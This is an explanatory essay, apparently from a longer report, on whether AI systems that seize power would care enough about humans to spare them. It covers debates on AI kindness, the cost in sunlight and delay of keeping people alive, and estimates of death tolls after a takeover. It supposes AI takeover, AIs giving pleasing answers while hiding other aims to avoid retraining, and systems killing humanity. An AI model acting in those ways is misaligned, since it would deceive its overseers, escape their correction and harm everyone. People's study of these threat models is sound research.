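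Optimists can point out that all these models learned from human writing, which is full of concern for people. Models from different companies rank saving lives above receiving money, and Trhlik and colleagues found that this broad order held through every change of setting. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were generally more averse to outcomes that gave AIs coercive power, though some capable models were exceptions. If such preferences last, a large share of future systems would care about humans at least a little.

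Pessimists reply that these results come from systems with no power, trained to give answers that people like. A system with quite different aims would have reason to give the same answers while developers could still retrain it. More capable systems would also have options that no experiment has offered, such as taking the whole planet's resources at no risk. Choosing a stranger's life over a sum of money is weak evidence of how a system would choose then.

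The two sides also disagree about what should count as evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that pessimists' predictions can't be proved wrong. If the decent behaviour of each new model isn't evidence against those predictions, it is hard to see what would change a pessimist's mind before it was too late. One reader replied that it is unreasonable to accept only empirical evidence and ignore other arguments. The paper's complaint is partly fair, because pessimists would surely cite it as evidence if models routinely preferred money to human lives. Decent answers should therefore count as some evidence against pessimism, but weaker evidence than the opposite result would be for it, because developers train models to give decent answers and a model could learn to give them whatever its aims.

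Both sides' accounts suggest that either nearly every company's systems would keep the concern for people they learned from human writing, or nearly every company's systems would lose it as they became more capable. Variety would matter more if some companies' training made that concern last and other companies' training did not. Existing comparisons can't show how likely that is, because they measure only how concerned models seem now. A better test would take models from several companies, train each one hard on a task that rewards ignoring people, and see whether some keep their concern for humans longer than others.

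## Would an AI system care about humans in a way that would save them?

Tests of today's models can't show how a system would treat people once it had all the power, so the debate about caring has relied mostly on general arguments about minds. The fullest exchange took place in 2023, in the comments on Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Soares wants all creatures to enjoy themselves in their own ways, but he thinks an AI will share that wish only if somebody works out how to put it there. He regards the wish as a human trait, like a taste for vanilla ice cream. He was writing for people who accept that an AI might not share their taste in ice cream but expect a clever enough one to value other minds automatically.

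Christiano agreed that nobody can count on AIs having such broad concern for others. But he objected to an idea he saw behind the essay, that AIs will care so little about people that they would kill everyone for their atoms. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum that hosted the exchange, also expects AIs not to be kind, but for different reasons.

### A very small amount of kindness

Christiano uses "kindness" to mean respecting the preferences of whatever weak creatures happen to exist, which is different from liking to have them around. Someone who cared only about how cows look could replace them with prettier cow-shaped objects, whereas a kind person wants the actual cows to get what they want. Christiano measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend on respecting such preferences. When the weak creatures are people, that share is the AI system's weight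 on humans, or how much of its resources it would spend on human welfare.

He is asking whether an AI would give humans even a very small weight. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on weaker creatures, while he reads Soares and Yudkowsky as 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He finds it striking to be so sure that the next very capable minds would be a million times less kind than humans, the only ones anyone has observed. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year. A millionth would then be about $100 million a year, and the world surely spends more than that on nature reserves alone.

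Christiano expects some kindness in AIs because he expects their values to be messy. If a system's aims have many separate parts, any of them could turn out to be kind, and the less the parts have in common, the more chances there are of this. This applies the argument from many systems to the parts of a single mind, and it has the same weakness, which is that the parts may not be independent. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It* that an AI's small preferences wouldn't be, because its other preferences would distort them.

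Competition between systems wouldn't quickly remove such a small preference. Suppose a system spends a millionth of its output on people and reinvests the rest. After a hundred doublings of its industry, it would be less than 0.01% smaller than an equally capable rival that spent nothing on them. This assumes that protecting people takes only a millionth of its output, which might not hold in a close race. If nothing selects against slight kindness, whether a system has any depends on the quirks of how training shapes minds, and Christiano doesn't see how anyone could be confident about those.

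Even if sparing humans would take few of an AI system's resources, the system would still have to want to do it. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* (2024), compares the Earth's sunlight, about one part in two billion of what the sun gives off, to $77 from the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that is no reason to expect him to do it. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random $77 purchases, he could make only about two billion of them out of far more possible ones, so the stranger would probably get nothing.

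Christiano would agree about a system that didn't care at all. The two disagree about whether concern for existing weak creatures is one arbitrary aim among countless others or something minds acquire fairly often.

### Was human kindness an accident?

Christiano's main evidence that minds acquire kindness fairly often is that humans did. One objection is that any species could argue this way from its own peculiarities. Humans love art, but it would be silly to conclude that AIs probably will too. Christiano replies that any species about to build a mind more powerful than its own would want to know whether that mind would spare it, so people aren't asking about kindness because they happen to be kind.

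If he is right, a single example is strong evidence that kindness isn't extremely rare. Suppose you are 99% sure that only one mind in a million is kind, and allow a 1% chance that half of all minds are. Meeting one kind mind is 500,000 times more likely if half of them are kind, so you would then be more than 99.9% sure that kindness is common. But this calculation treats all minds as draws from one pool, and evolution produced humans by a very different process from the one developers use to make AIs.

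Yudkowsky and Soares stress that difference in *Human Values Are Contingent*, from If Anyone Builds It, which traces how humans may have become kind. Our ancestors needed to predict other members of their group, who had brains like their own, so evolution could reuse each person's brain as a model of everyone else's. People end up feeling some of what they model in others, which is why they wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe. Training can't use this shortcut, because an AI doesn't have a human body or start with a humanlike brain, and has to learn about people as something unlike itself.

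Yudkowsky and Soares think human concern for outsiders also depended on other circumstances. They suspect that feelings for family and friends blurred into a general goodwill because early humans formed alliances before they could reason explicitly about who was related to whom. Aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups might have favoured relatives exactly in proportion to shared descent, and cared about nobody else. Yudkowsky and Soares also credit the Christian belief that God made all people with a large part in ending most slavery, and they doubt that every course of history would have led humanity to the same view. They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think a typical AI is much less likely to care than a typical alien.

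Yudkowsky had earlier given a similar list of about ten causes, which Christiano thought supported the opposite conclusion. Nothing on the list suggested humans had been unusually lucky with all ten. If a species can become kind in many ways, other minds will probably have some causes of kindness of their own. The more causes contribute, the more their effects average out.

Suppose kindness has ten possible causes, each present in half of all minds, independently of the others. If any one cause is enough to produce a little kindness, 1,023 minds in 1,024 will have some, but if all ten are needed, only one in 1,024 will. For small amounts of kindness, the first assumption seems closer to the truth, since people can wince at a stranger's pain without any religious belief. But the causes aren't independent. A shared brain design, a feeling for kin and a need for allies all come from evolving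 among similar creatures, so an AI could easily lack all of them.

An AI could also become kind because developers train it to imitate the writing of people, who are mostly somewhat kind, and then reward it for treating users well. Yudkowsky expects this training to produce something other than the kindness developers intend, much as evolution favoured eating well and having children but produced humans, who invented ice cream and condoms. Christiano finds this inconsistent, because Yudkowsky also accepts that weaker pressures of the same sort gave humans a kindness that has lasted in a world very unlike the one they evolved in. Christiano doesn't think such arguments can show that the chance of a slightly kind AI is close to zero.

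*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that empathy can arise in the ordinary course of learning what is rewarding. It concedes that empathy hasn't kept humans from waging war on one another for much of their history.

Christiano found one argument for pessimism compelling. Humans became kind while they were still fairly stupid, and evolution had little time to change them afterwards, but developers keep training an AI system as it gets smarter, so training can continue to remove whatever lowers its score. He answered that this matters only if kindness is a disadvantage in training, though he agreed that a system trained for long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious liability would lose it. For example, a company might train a system to win negotiations or outcompete other firms, and concern for the people on the other side would then lower its reward.

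Another commenter proposed training AIs in groups where cooperation is rewarded, since living among equals may have led humans to care about others. Soares had already discussed a version of this hope in *Niceness is unnatural*. In that version, people benefit from caring sincerely because others can tell when they are pretending, and an AI might learn to care for the same reason. Soares argued there that caring is only one way to earn trust. An AI could also build a reputation for honesty, let its partners inspect its reasoning, or merge with them. If he is right, many AIs could cooperate reliably with one another and leave out humans, who would have little to offer.

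### The comparison with animals

People do a great deal of harm to weaker creatures. Christiano doesn't deny this, but he says that people kill cows to get something else they want, and wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. Humanity still spends far more on meat, milk and eggs than on protecting animals, and a farmed chicken would be better off if people had never become powerful. The comparison with AI systems is encouraging only if, after a takeover, they would gain almost nothing from killing humans, as people gain almost nothing from killing songbirds.

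Kindness towards living animals doesn't always include a wish for their species to continue. One commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free* likes chickens and would spend a large part of their resources to end factory farming, but wouldn't mind at all if the future had no chickens. An AI with the same attitude to humans might let everyone alive today live out a pleasant life and then let humanity die out.

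Soares doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. He guesses that people who met a young alien civilisation would also rather teach it about friendship than grant its wishes. He suggests that conservationists with enough power might redesign nature to end the suffering of wild animals. An AI that is fond of humans could likewise prefer a related goal and use its resources for that instead, even if leaving people as they are would take very few.

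Christiano thinks most people would ask the creatures whether they wanted the proposed help, and would try something else if they didn't. He thinks only an unusual sort of utilitarian would insist on improving them even if that destroyed them. He imagines two members of a weaker species that can talk, waiting for humans to arrive. One hopes that the humans, who gain nothing by murder and care slightly about being nice, will leave the species a trillionth of the universe's resources to live as it pleases. The other is sure that the humans will have strong opinions about how the species' society should look, and will impose changes as bad as murder. Christiano thinks the hopeful one understands humans better.

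He is probably right about humans. But people learned how to help one another partly because those they helped could complain, refuse and fight back. After a takeover, humans could still complain, but they could no longer refuse or fight back. An AI would at least understand the complaints, and today's models have had a lot of practice adjusting to users' objections.

### What counts as helping

What people want depends on how one asks, so asking them doesn't settle everything. A system could go by what people say, by what their behaviour suggests, or by what they would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. Yudkowsky calls the last of these coherent extrapolated volition. Soares asks whether a system that satisfied a baby's preferences would let it grow up. He worries less that people would hate an AI's help than that they would agree to every step and end up somewhere they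 would never have chosen at the start. Many teenagers hold foolish philosophies, and some would commit to them for ever if they had the power.

Soares therefore doubts that most AIs would care about people's preferences in the right sense, even if they cared in some sense. Christiano replied that a system doesn't need to work out anyone's extrapolated volition to avoid killing them, and that ordinary ideas such as autonomy and self-determination would be enough.

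Yudkowsky and Soares also describe two ways an AI could be partly aligned in If Anyone Builds It. An AI that had all of humanity's values but gave them very little weight would spend most of the universe on other things and a little on a good place for people. If it had most of humanity's values at full strength but lacked one, the result could be far worse. They imagine that an AI with every human value except the liking for novelty would find the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't expect this to happen, since anyone able to get so close could probably fix the last mistake.

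Believers in value fragility think that the worth of a future behaves much more like the product of its ingredients than their sum. Suppose a good future has ten ingredients, and an AI provides nine of them in full and none of the tenth. People would get 90% of what they could have had if worth is the sum, but nothing if it is the product. Survival needs far fewer ingredients, and the people in the example who live the same day endlessly are still alive.

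Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an AI that picks up preferences from everything it reads, as people sometimes do. Training data often mentions the idea of free people getting what they want, so this might become one of the AI's millions of small preferences. They doubt that AIs work like this, and suspect that humans do because of peer pressure and their tribal past. An AI that absorbed whatever people write about would care roughly as much about hell as about heaven, unless something biased it towards the things people speak well of. Current training does include such a bias, but rewarding kind behaviour may not produce a preference for kindness.

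### Whether kindness would last

Habryka thinks a system could start out kind and then reason its way to something else. He expects a system that becomes much more intelligent to replace many of its concepts, including "existing", "weak", "agent" and "preference". He compares this to people stopping their offerings to sky gods and harvest spirits. Their ancestors might have thought that heartless, but people stopped because the concept no longer made sense to them, not because they had turned against the gods. An AI could end up being kind, by its own standards, to something quite unlike present-day humans. He speculates that a language model's ideal human might be a mind even better at producing internet text than real people are. He expects that even he, after enough reflection, would probably give no special consideration to the beings who happened to be alive in 2022.

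Christiano answered that this is a claim about humans as much as about AIs, and he doesn't believe that people would discard 99% of their kindness to existing creatures if they had long enough to think. Greenblatt also found it implausible that most people, on reflection, would want to kill others who wanted to go on living. He added that many agents will probably make trades and commitments before they finish reflecting, so preferences that wouldn't survive reflection could still have lasting influence.

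Another reply is that a slightly kind system would protect its kindness by avoiding further reflection if it could see that this would lead it to something horrifying. Habryka responded that the outcome wouldn't horrify the system. For example, many people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, have reasoned their way to the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. They are happy with how they got there, but he finds it deeply horrifying.

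Habryka's argument gives more reason to doubt that humanity would survive into the distant future than that it would survive the first years after a takeover. A system that expected its ideas to change would have a reason to keep people alive, because it could replace them later but couldn't easily bring them back once they were dead. However, it might decide that recordings of their brains would serve the same purpose and take fewer resources.

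Soares changed his mind slightly during the exchange. He had guessed that people would die, though he wasn't sure whether he would put the probability above 90%. By the end he thought a misaligned AI might instead keep existing humans and warp them in a direction it preferred, since stray drives might commonly develop into caring about existing agents. He thought the argument might support at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of this, but didn't know what probability he would settle on.

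### A thousand odd aims

Soares and Yudkowsky think this problem also defeats the hope that some AIs would protect humans if there were many of them. In *If Anyone Builds It* they write that at least some of the AIs would specifically have to want flourishing people to stick around, and that a promise made while the AIs are young isn't enough. Keeping people flourishing would have to be the most efficient way to get whatever those AIs, or their successors, really want.

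The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined a version of value fragility in which many agents shape the future together, none has exactly your values, and the result is still worth very little to you.

Having many AI agents with different values could fail to help humans in at least two ways. The agents might merge their aims into one compromise and act as a single agent, in which case their number would make no difference. Or they might divide up the universe and fill one part with paperclips, another with staples and another with thumbtacks, and someone who cares about none of these would gain nothing from the variety.

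Carlsmith considers why people might still be right to feel safer with many agents. The hope that one of them will share your values is weak if only an exact match will do. Another possibility he considers is that rivals might limit each agent to 90% of what it wants, and that the real damage comes from pursuing the last 10%. He couldn't think of a convincing example, and points out that an agent with fewer options can still push as hard as possible within them. He also considers whether interaction between agents with different aims may produce something healthier, as it does in an ecosystem or a society. He finds this worth exploring, but doesn't see why the result should be better for someone whose values none of the agents share.

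Carlsmith is also unsure how fragile values are. He thinks examples about paperclips may exaggerate the problem, because paperclips are nothing like what people want. Developers try to make their models helpful, harmless and honest. A system with slightly wrong ideas of those three qualities might have to pursue them to great extremes before it acted very differently from a good one. It might also have rules about its own conduct as well as goals. A rule against killing people would be useful even if the system didn't want them to flourish, because the rule wouldn't compete with the system's other aims for resources.

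Such a rule protects people much better when only one system has power. If a single system controls everything and refuses to kill, people may live, but if ten systems share the planet, one system's refusal doesn't stop the other nine, whose factories could still make the Earth too hot to live on. Another commenter's suggestion, that a helper unsure of what weaker creatures want can always leave them alone, has the same problem, because being left alone could be fatal for people in the path of another system's industry. With several systems in power, at least one has to want people protected and be willing to use some of its resources to protect them.

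### Survival is a wider target than a good future

In most of the seven cases that Yudkowsky and Soares list of slight caring gone wrong, people are still alive.

| What the system does | Do people survive? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grants any wish, with no safeguards | No | Somebody wishes for the end of humanity |
| Keeps people apart and gives them limited wishes | Yes | All but the most careful ruin their minds or lives |
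| Builds a small world that satisfies every apparent desire | Yes | Desires for spite and revenge fill it with cruelty |
| Governs by the values of the 2020s for ever | Yes | People can never outgrow them |
| Steers humanity's growth towards its own tastes | Yes, at least at first | People become something twisted |
| Counts nearly all life forms equally as people | Probably not | It builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals |
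| Digitises everyone and leaves them alone | Only as uploads | Whoever masters the simulation first rules for ever |

The number of survivors doesn't indicate how likely survival is, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect most AIs never to care even this much. But the list supports the claim that slight caring won't lead to a good future much better than the claim that it won't keep people alive. Getting one detail of human happiness wrong may be enough to ruin the future by most people's standards, but a system can get nearly every detail wrong and still keep humans alive.

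But survival isn't always worth having. One participant in the discussion with Christiano might prefer that a misaligned AI kill everyone, because a system with a trace of kindness could also take slight pleasure in exercising power over others. Christiano asks whether people would consider the outcome as bad as death, a standard that requires more than bare survival but less than a good future. Most people wouldn't consider the table's world of eternal 2020s values as bad as death, but they might feel that way about the world of spite and revenge.

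The benefit of having many systems depends heavily on which of these outcomes one hopes for. Suppose that 20% of systems would care in a way that keeps people alive, 5% in a way that also gives them lives they find better than death, and one in a million in a way that gives them a future as good as the one they would have made for themselves. With five independent systems, the chance that at least one cares in the required way is 67% for survival, 23% for a life better than death, and five in a million for the good future. The percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Adding a few systems raises the chance of an outcome substantially if a fair share of systems would produce it, but very little if almost none would.

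The systems wouldn't be fully independent, but the form their concern takes may vary much more than whether training can produce any concern at all. Habryka expects reflection to take different minds to very different places, and says there may be thousands or even millions of ways for their ideas of kindness to diverge. That is discouraging for anyone relying on one particular system to get it right, but it also means that five systems that all began with some concern for people could end up with five different versions of it, and only one would need to include keeping people alive.

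If there is a 50% chance that training can produce any concern for people, and each system would then have an independent 20% chance of caring in a way that keeps them alive, people have a 10% chance of surviving with one system and a 34% chance with five. This assumes that a caring system can protect people from the others. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the variety of human values as a bad sign, because engineers want a process that gives the same result every time. But if people have already lost control, they are better off with a process that gives varied results than with one that reliably produces indifference.

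AI systems that care about humans in different ways could come into conflict, because there is only one human population. One system might want to leave people as they are, another to cure them of cruelty, and a third to give them whatever they asked for. If the systems were content to look after uploaded copies of people, each could have its own. But they would have to agree on a plan for the people on Earth, and a system that liked people as they are might have to defend them against one determined to improve them.

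## How little caring is enough to keep humans alive?

A system that wants people to live will save them only if it wants this more than what it would have to give up. Optimists think it would have to give up so little that even slight concern for people would be enough. The two main losses would be the sunlight people need, which the system could otherwise collect, and the time spent holding back its industry until they were safe.

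### The cost in sunlight

Suppose a system surrounds the sun with a swarm of solar collectors. The Earth is a disc of radius R, about 6,400 kilometres, at a distance d of about 150 million kilometres. The share of sunlight that hits it is the area of the disc divided by the area of a sphere of radius d:

πR² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

That is about one part in 2.2 billion. A gap in the swarm that let through only this light would have to follow the Earth around its orbit. A fixed gap would have to be a band all the way around the swarm, as wide as the Earth looks from the sun. This band would cover R/d of the sphere, or about 4 × 10^-5, which is some 94,000 times the area of the moving gap. Nearly all the light that escaped through it would miss the Earth, because the Earth is behind only a tiny part of the band at any moment.

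Both figures treat the sun as a point, but it is 109 times as wide as the Earth, and light reaches us from its whole face. If the collectors were as far out as Mercury, the narrow band would let through light from only a thin strip of the sun, and the Earth would get less than 1% of its usual sunlight. To let through full sunlight, the gap would have to cover about 1.4 × 10^-5 of the swarm if it moved with the Earth, and about 0.7% if it stayed still. The system would have its own reason to put more collectors farther out, since they would catch the light that missed the Earth. The share of sunlight it gave up would then fall back towards 4.5 × 10^-10.

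People could live on far less light than the whole planet receives. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food would take much more, but keeping people alive in a shelter would still take far less energy than keeping the whole planet alive.

### The cost in time

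An AI system that intends to spread beyond the solar system would lose little by leaving humans the entire sun. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates that all the galaxies a civilisation could still reach from Earth together give off about 10^20 times as much power as the sun.

The system would lose much more through delay, because the expansion of space keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Ord calculates that each year about three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies are lost and the reachable volume shrinks by one part in 5 billion. The proportion is much the same for spacecraft travelling at 2% to 100% of the speed of light. A month's delay would therefore lose the system about 1.7 × 10^-11 of everything it could ever have, and a five-year delay about a billionth.

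In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that this would use up well under a billionth of the resources that AIs will eventually have, which fits Ord's figures. In the Redwood Research comments, he suggests that a system could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause if necessary while it moved people in, then continue. If it instead left the Earth mostly intact and did more of its growing in space, he expects a delay of less than three years and probably less than one. Even a three-year delay would lose only about 6 × 10^-10 of the AIs' eventual resources. These delays are guesses, since nobody has worked out how to evacuate eight billion people.

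Greenblatt thinks that keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth of the available resources. At Ord's rate, a delay of less than two days would lose that much. When a commenter questioned the gap between the two figures, Greenblatt answered that uploading also uses up resources mainly through delay, while the system gathers and scans people before they die, and that the two delays seem comparable. Uploading may therefore take more than a trillionth.

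| What the system gives up | Cost | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Power for eight billion human bodies | 2 × 10^-15 | the sun's output |
| The light that falls on the Earth | 4.5 × 10^-10 | the sun's output |
| A fixed gap at Mercury's distance, with full sunlight | 0.7% | the sun's output |
| The whole sun | 10^-20 | all reachable resources |
| Uploads only (Greenblatt) | about 10^-12 | all reachable resources |
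| One month's delay | 1.7 × 10^-11 | all reachable resources |
| Three years' delay | 6 × 10^-10 | all reachable resources |

A system that cared about other animals nearly as much as about people would have to give up more to protect them all. One of Greenblatt's commenters pointed out that it would have to rescue whole ecosystems, which are much harder to move into shelters. A system would also give up more by sparing humans if it had a particular use for the Earth or preferred nearby resources.

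### What the Arnault analogy refutes

A system needs some reason to spare the Earth, however little it loses by doing so, just as Bernard Arnault needs a reason to give a stranger $77. Yudkowsky uses this comparison to attack one claim, which he says is common among people who want AI to advance as fast as possible: that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. A system that leaves a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth has slightly less energy for everything else it wants. If it cares about nothing on Earth, it has no reason to accept even that loss.

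The analogy refutes that claim, but it doesn't show that an AI would not care about people, which Yudkowsky says is a separate argument. He writes that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, and whether he wants to matters far more than how rich he is.

Some readers thought Arnault was a poor example. One worked out that he has given about $100 million to charity, around 0.1% of his wealth, so he does spare something for the less fortunate. Spread over everyone on Earth, though, that comes to about a cent each. Another reader thought Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. A third replied that if an advanced AI gave its human creators an Earth, all the generations of AI in between might want one too. A system that set aside a millionth of its resources for weaker beings could give a billionth each to a thousand groups, but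 not to a million.

Yudkowsky also asks why anyone who could make an AI care about humanity would need the solar system to be large. Size matters because they might manage to make the AI care only slightly. An AI would need a strong concern for people to spend a tenth of its resources on saving them, but a very weak concern could be enough if saving them takes only a billionth.

### How much weight a system needs

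A system acting alone can afford to keep people alive if

power share × weight on humans ≥ cost

where the cost is a fraction of all resources. The left-hand side is the fraction of all resources that the system would spend on people. Suppose it has a 1% power share and puts a weight of one in a million on humans. It would spend 10^-8 of everything, ten times what it needs if keeping people physically alive costs 10^-9. With a weight of one in 100 million, it would spend only 10^-10, which is too little for that but enough for uploads at 10^-12.

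The smallest weight an AI can put on humans and still keep them alive is the share of all resources needed to do so, divided by the AI's share of power. If keeping humans alive takes a billionth of all resources, a sole ruler needs a weight of one in a billion, one of five equal systems needs one in 200 million, and one of a thousand needs one in a million. Dividing power among more systems therefore makes each protector weaker. But Christiano and the pessimists disagree over whether an AI's weight on humans would be nearer a millionth or below a trillionth. For a lone protector, that difference matters more than whether it has five rivals or fifty.

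The test covers only what a system can do with its own resources. A system with 1% of the power can slow its own factories, but it would have to compensate the others for slowing theirs. In a race between systems, it could lose much of its share through even a short delay.

### A fraction of everything or a fixed amount

The test also assumes that a system that cares slightly about humans will spend a small fraction of its resources on them. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes called this a fallacy. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will just buy peaches, rather than spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, a billionth of the reachable universe is about 20 galaxies, and a system might like having humans around but still prefer an extra galaxy of a hundred billion stars.

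Another commenter's example, meant to show how slight caring could save people, illustrates the problem. Suppose an AI counts each human death as a loss of one unit and gains 1,000 units from every star it uses. The deaths of all eight billion people would then matter as much to it as losing eight million stars. By Ord's estimate, delay loses thousands of stars every second, so this AI would let everyone die rather than wait much more than two hours.

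Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means being willing to use something like a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large they are. He would call the attitude to apples a slight preference instead. He thinks slight caring is fairly natural, since even people with quite utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. One critic found it absurd to expect this of a superintelligence, because a mind that ignored how much was at stake would be worse at many other things. Greenblatt didn't think it obvious that advanced minds would care only about how matter ends up arranged and always value twice as much of what they want twice as highly.

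His reply makes his position consistent, but it also makes the required kind of caring rarer. An AI could sincerely prefer a world with humans in it, and choose that world in every test where it didn't have to give anything up, yet still not care enough to keep them alive. A rule against killing people would avoid this problem because it would apply equally however large the universe on offer was.

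### Impatience and neglect

A system that passes the test might still let people die, even with no rivals, for example because it is impatient. Delay matters little to a system that cares only how many galaxies it gets, not when it gets them. But if the system values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, delaying all its plans by a month reduces their value by about 0.08%, some 50 million times the loss from the galaxies it would miss. Even a sole ruler would then need to give humans a weight of nearly one in a thousand to accept the delay.

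Greenblatt recognises this problem and answers that impatient AIs are less likely to take over. They would value the gains from a takeover much less if they had to wait for them, and they would be more willing to accept a deal from humans in the meantime. This is a good answer for very impatient systems. But a discount of 1% a year would hardly deter a system from a takeover that lasted a few years, and it would still outweigh a small concern for people if saving them meant delaying everything.

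The other failure is that the system never gets around to the rescue. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are very bad at acting on extremely small priorities that have nothing to do with their other work, even when these would take few resources. Organising the task can take more effort than the result seems worth. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might handle such things better, and considers this failure plausible but unlikely. The commenter with the peaches was less confident, because a long plan gives a system many chances to switch to something it likes more. If a system had a 95% chance of sticking with the rescue at each of a hundred steps, it would complete the rescue only 0.6% of the time. Any system able to take over the world must be good at finishing plans, but those would be plans for things it cared about a great deal. A rescue also has a deadline,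 because it must happen before the planet becomes too hot to live on.

Levin doubts that a hostile AI would decide whether to spare people by weighing what it would lose. He says that when today's AIs defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or openly malicious persona. He imagines a future system doing a physics experiment whose results overturn its whole understanding of the world, and then killing everyone even at great loss and risk to itself. Such a system would not spare people just because it would lose little by doing so.

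### What people estimate

Greenblatt estimates the probability of each step, assuming that a takeover happens. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else would pay them to. He puts the chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough at about 20%, because of impatience, neglect or a race between AIs. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and suffices. He then lowers the 20% to 15% because he sees perhaps a 30% chance of a large motive, meaning a weight above one in a thousand, which would probably overcome those obstacles. He concludes that industrial expansion has about a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance of killing everyone.

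Greenblatt also estimates deaths from causes other than industrial expansion. He gives a 4% chance that AIs would cause extinction because they actively wanted to kill people or do something equally bad to them. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He puts the total chance of extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected death toll is about half of humanity.

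The 85% depends heavily on trade with outside parties. In the Redwood Research comments, Greenblatt gave only a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. If the AIs care about acausal trade (cooperation between agents that cannot interact and that each act on a prediction of what the other would do), he gave a 75% chance that trade would provide a reason to spend that much, assuming nobody offered more for a different outcome. Elsewhere in the discussion, he gave a roughly 50% chance that an AI would be slightly kind. He had also become more pessimistic about industrial expansion, giving it perhaps a 35% chance of killing more than half of humanity.

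His commenters were even more pessimistic. One accepted the outline of the argument but put the chance that AIs would care even a little about people, for any reason, at no more than 10–15%, and the chance that they would do so because of preferences picked up in training at only about 1%. This commenter thought that developers who could make an AI's concern for people survive superintelligence would probably have prevented the takeover too. Another set an upper limit of about 25% on the chance that AIs would spare people out of niceness, and personally put it much lower. A third gave even odds that an AI would end up serving only its strongest motive, in which case any small concern for people would have no effect.

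Levin's forecast works out at about 89% of people dying if there is a takeover. He expects either few people or nearly everyone to die, and compares this with fatal airliner crashes, where about half kill everyone on board and only a small minority kill an intermediate share. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives no figure but calls it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare survival to a miracle cure that saves someone who has drunk poison but leaves them paralysed.

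All these numbers are judgements rather than measurements. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and one reader doubted that anyone knows enough to give a number. Few of the critics dispute that sparing people would take a tiny fraction of an AI's eventual resources. They disagree about whether an AI would care about people for its own reasons, with estimates from about 1% to 50%, and about whether it would consider that fraction small enough to give up.

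Having many systems could help with the first of these disagreements. If Greenblatt's 35% applies independently to each of five systems, there is an 88% chance that at least one cares as much as he specifies. But the chance stays at 35% if that figure only reflects doubt about AIs in general. A system with a fifth of the power and a weight of one in ten billion could justify only about five weeks' delay.

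## What could a caring minority obtain from an indifferent majority?

A caring minority can't keep the Earth liveable by slowing only its own factories. The indifferent systems hold most of the power, so they would have to agree to slow theirs too. They wouldn't spare humans as a favour, but they will give up a little sunlight or growth in exchange for anything they value more.

A hostile system would demand more than an indifferent one to spare humans, because it would give up the harm it wanted to do as well as the resources needed to spare them. If a system with a tenth of all power would spend a millionth of its resources on killing humans, it would want at least 10^-7 of all resources to leave them alone. That is at least a hundred times what Greenblatt expects sparing them to take. Carers that could easily compensate an indifferent system might have far too little to offer a hostile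 one.

After a takeover, people would have little of their own to trade. Those who expect humans to trade with superintelligences often cite the law of comparative advantage, which shows that a country can gain from trade even if it is worse at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example with hot dogs and buns, specialising lets the more productive country get the same meals with one hour's less work, and the other with five hours' less. But the calculation assumes that both countries go on existing. It doesn't show that people would use their land and sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could produce with the same resources. Yudkowsky points out that the law didn't make it more profitable for Europeans to trade with Native Americans than to take their land. A system that has its own resources and cares what happens to people would therefore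 have to trade on their behalf.

### Buying what others hardly want

Moral trade is an exchange in which at least one party pays for an outcome it values for moral reasons. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines a vegetarian called Victoria who pays people to give up meat, so she doesn't have to convince them that animals matter. If she chooses people who wouldn't find it hard, they are glad of the money, and she thinks the improvement in the world is worth what she spent.

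A buyer with unusual tastes can get most of what they want with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill describe a multi-millionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. Most owners would rather have his money than their coins, so he ends up with most of the coins. A few stay in museums or with owners too fond of them to sell.

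If no other system particularly wanted the Earth, systems that care about humans would be like a collector buying coins that their owners don't much want. But a collector can do without a few coins, whereas one system that refused to sell could ruin the whole purchase for the systems that care about humans.

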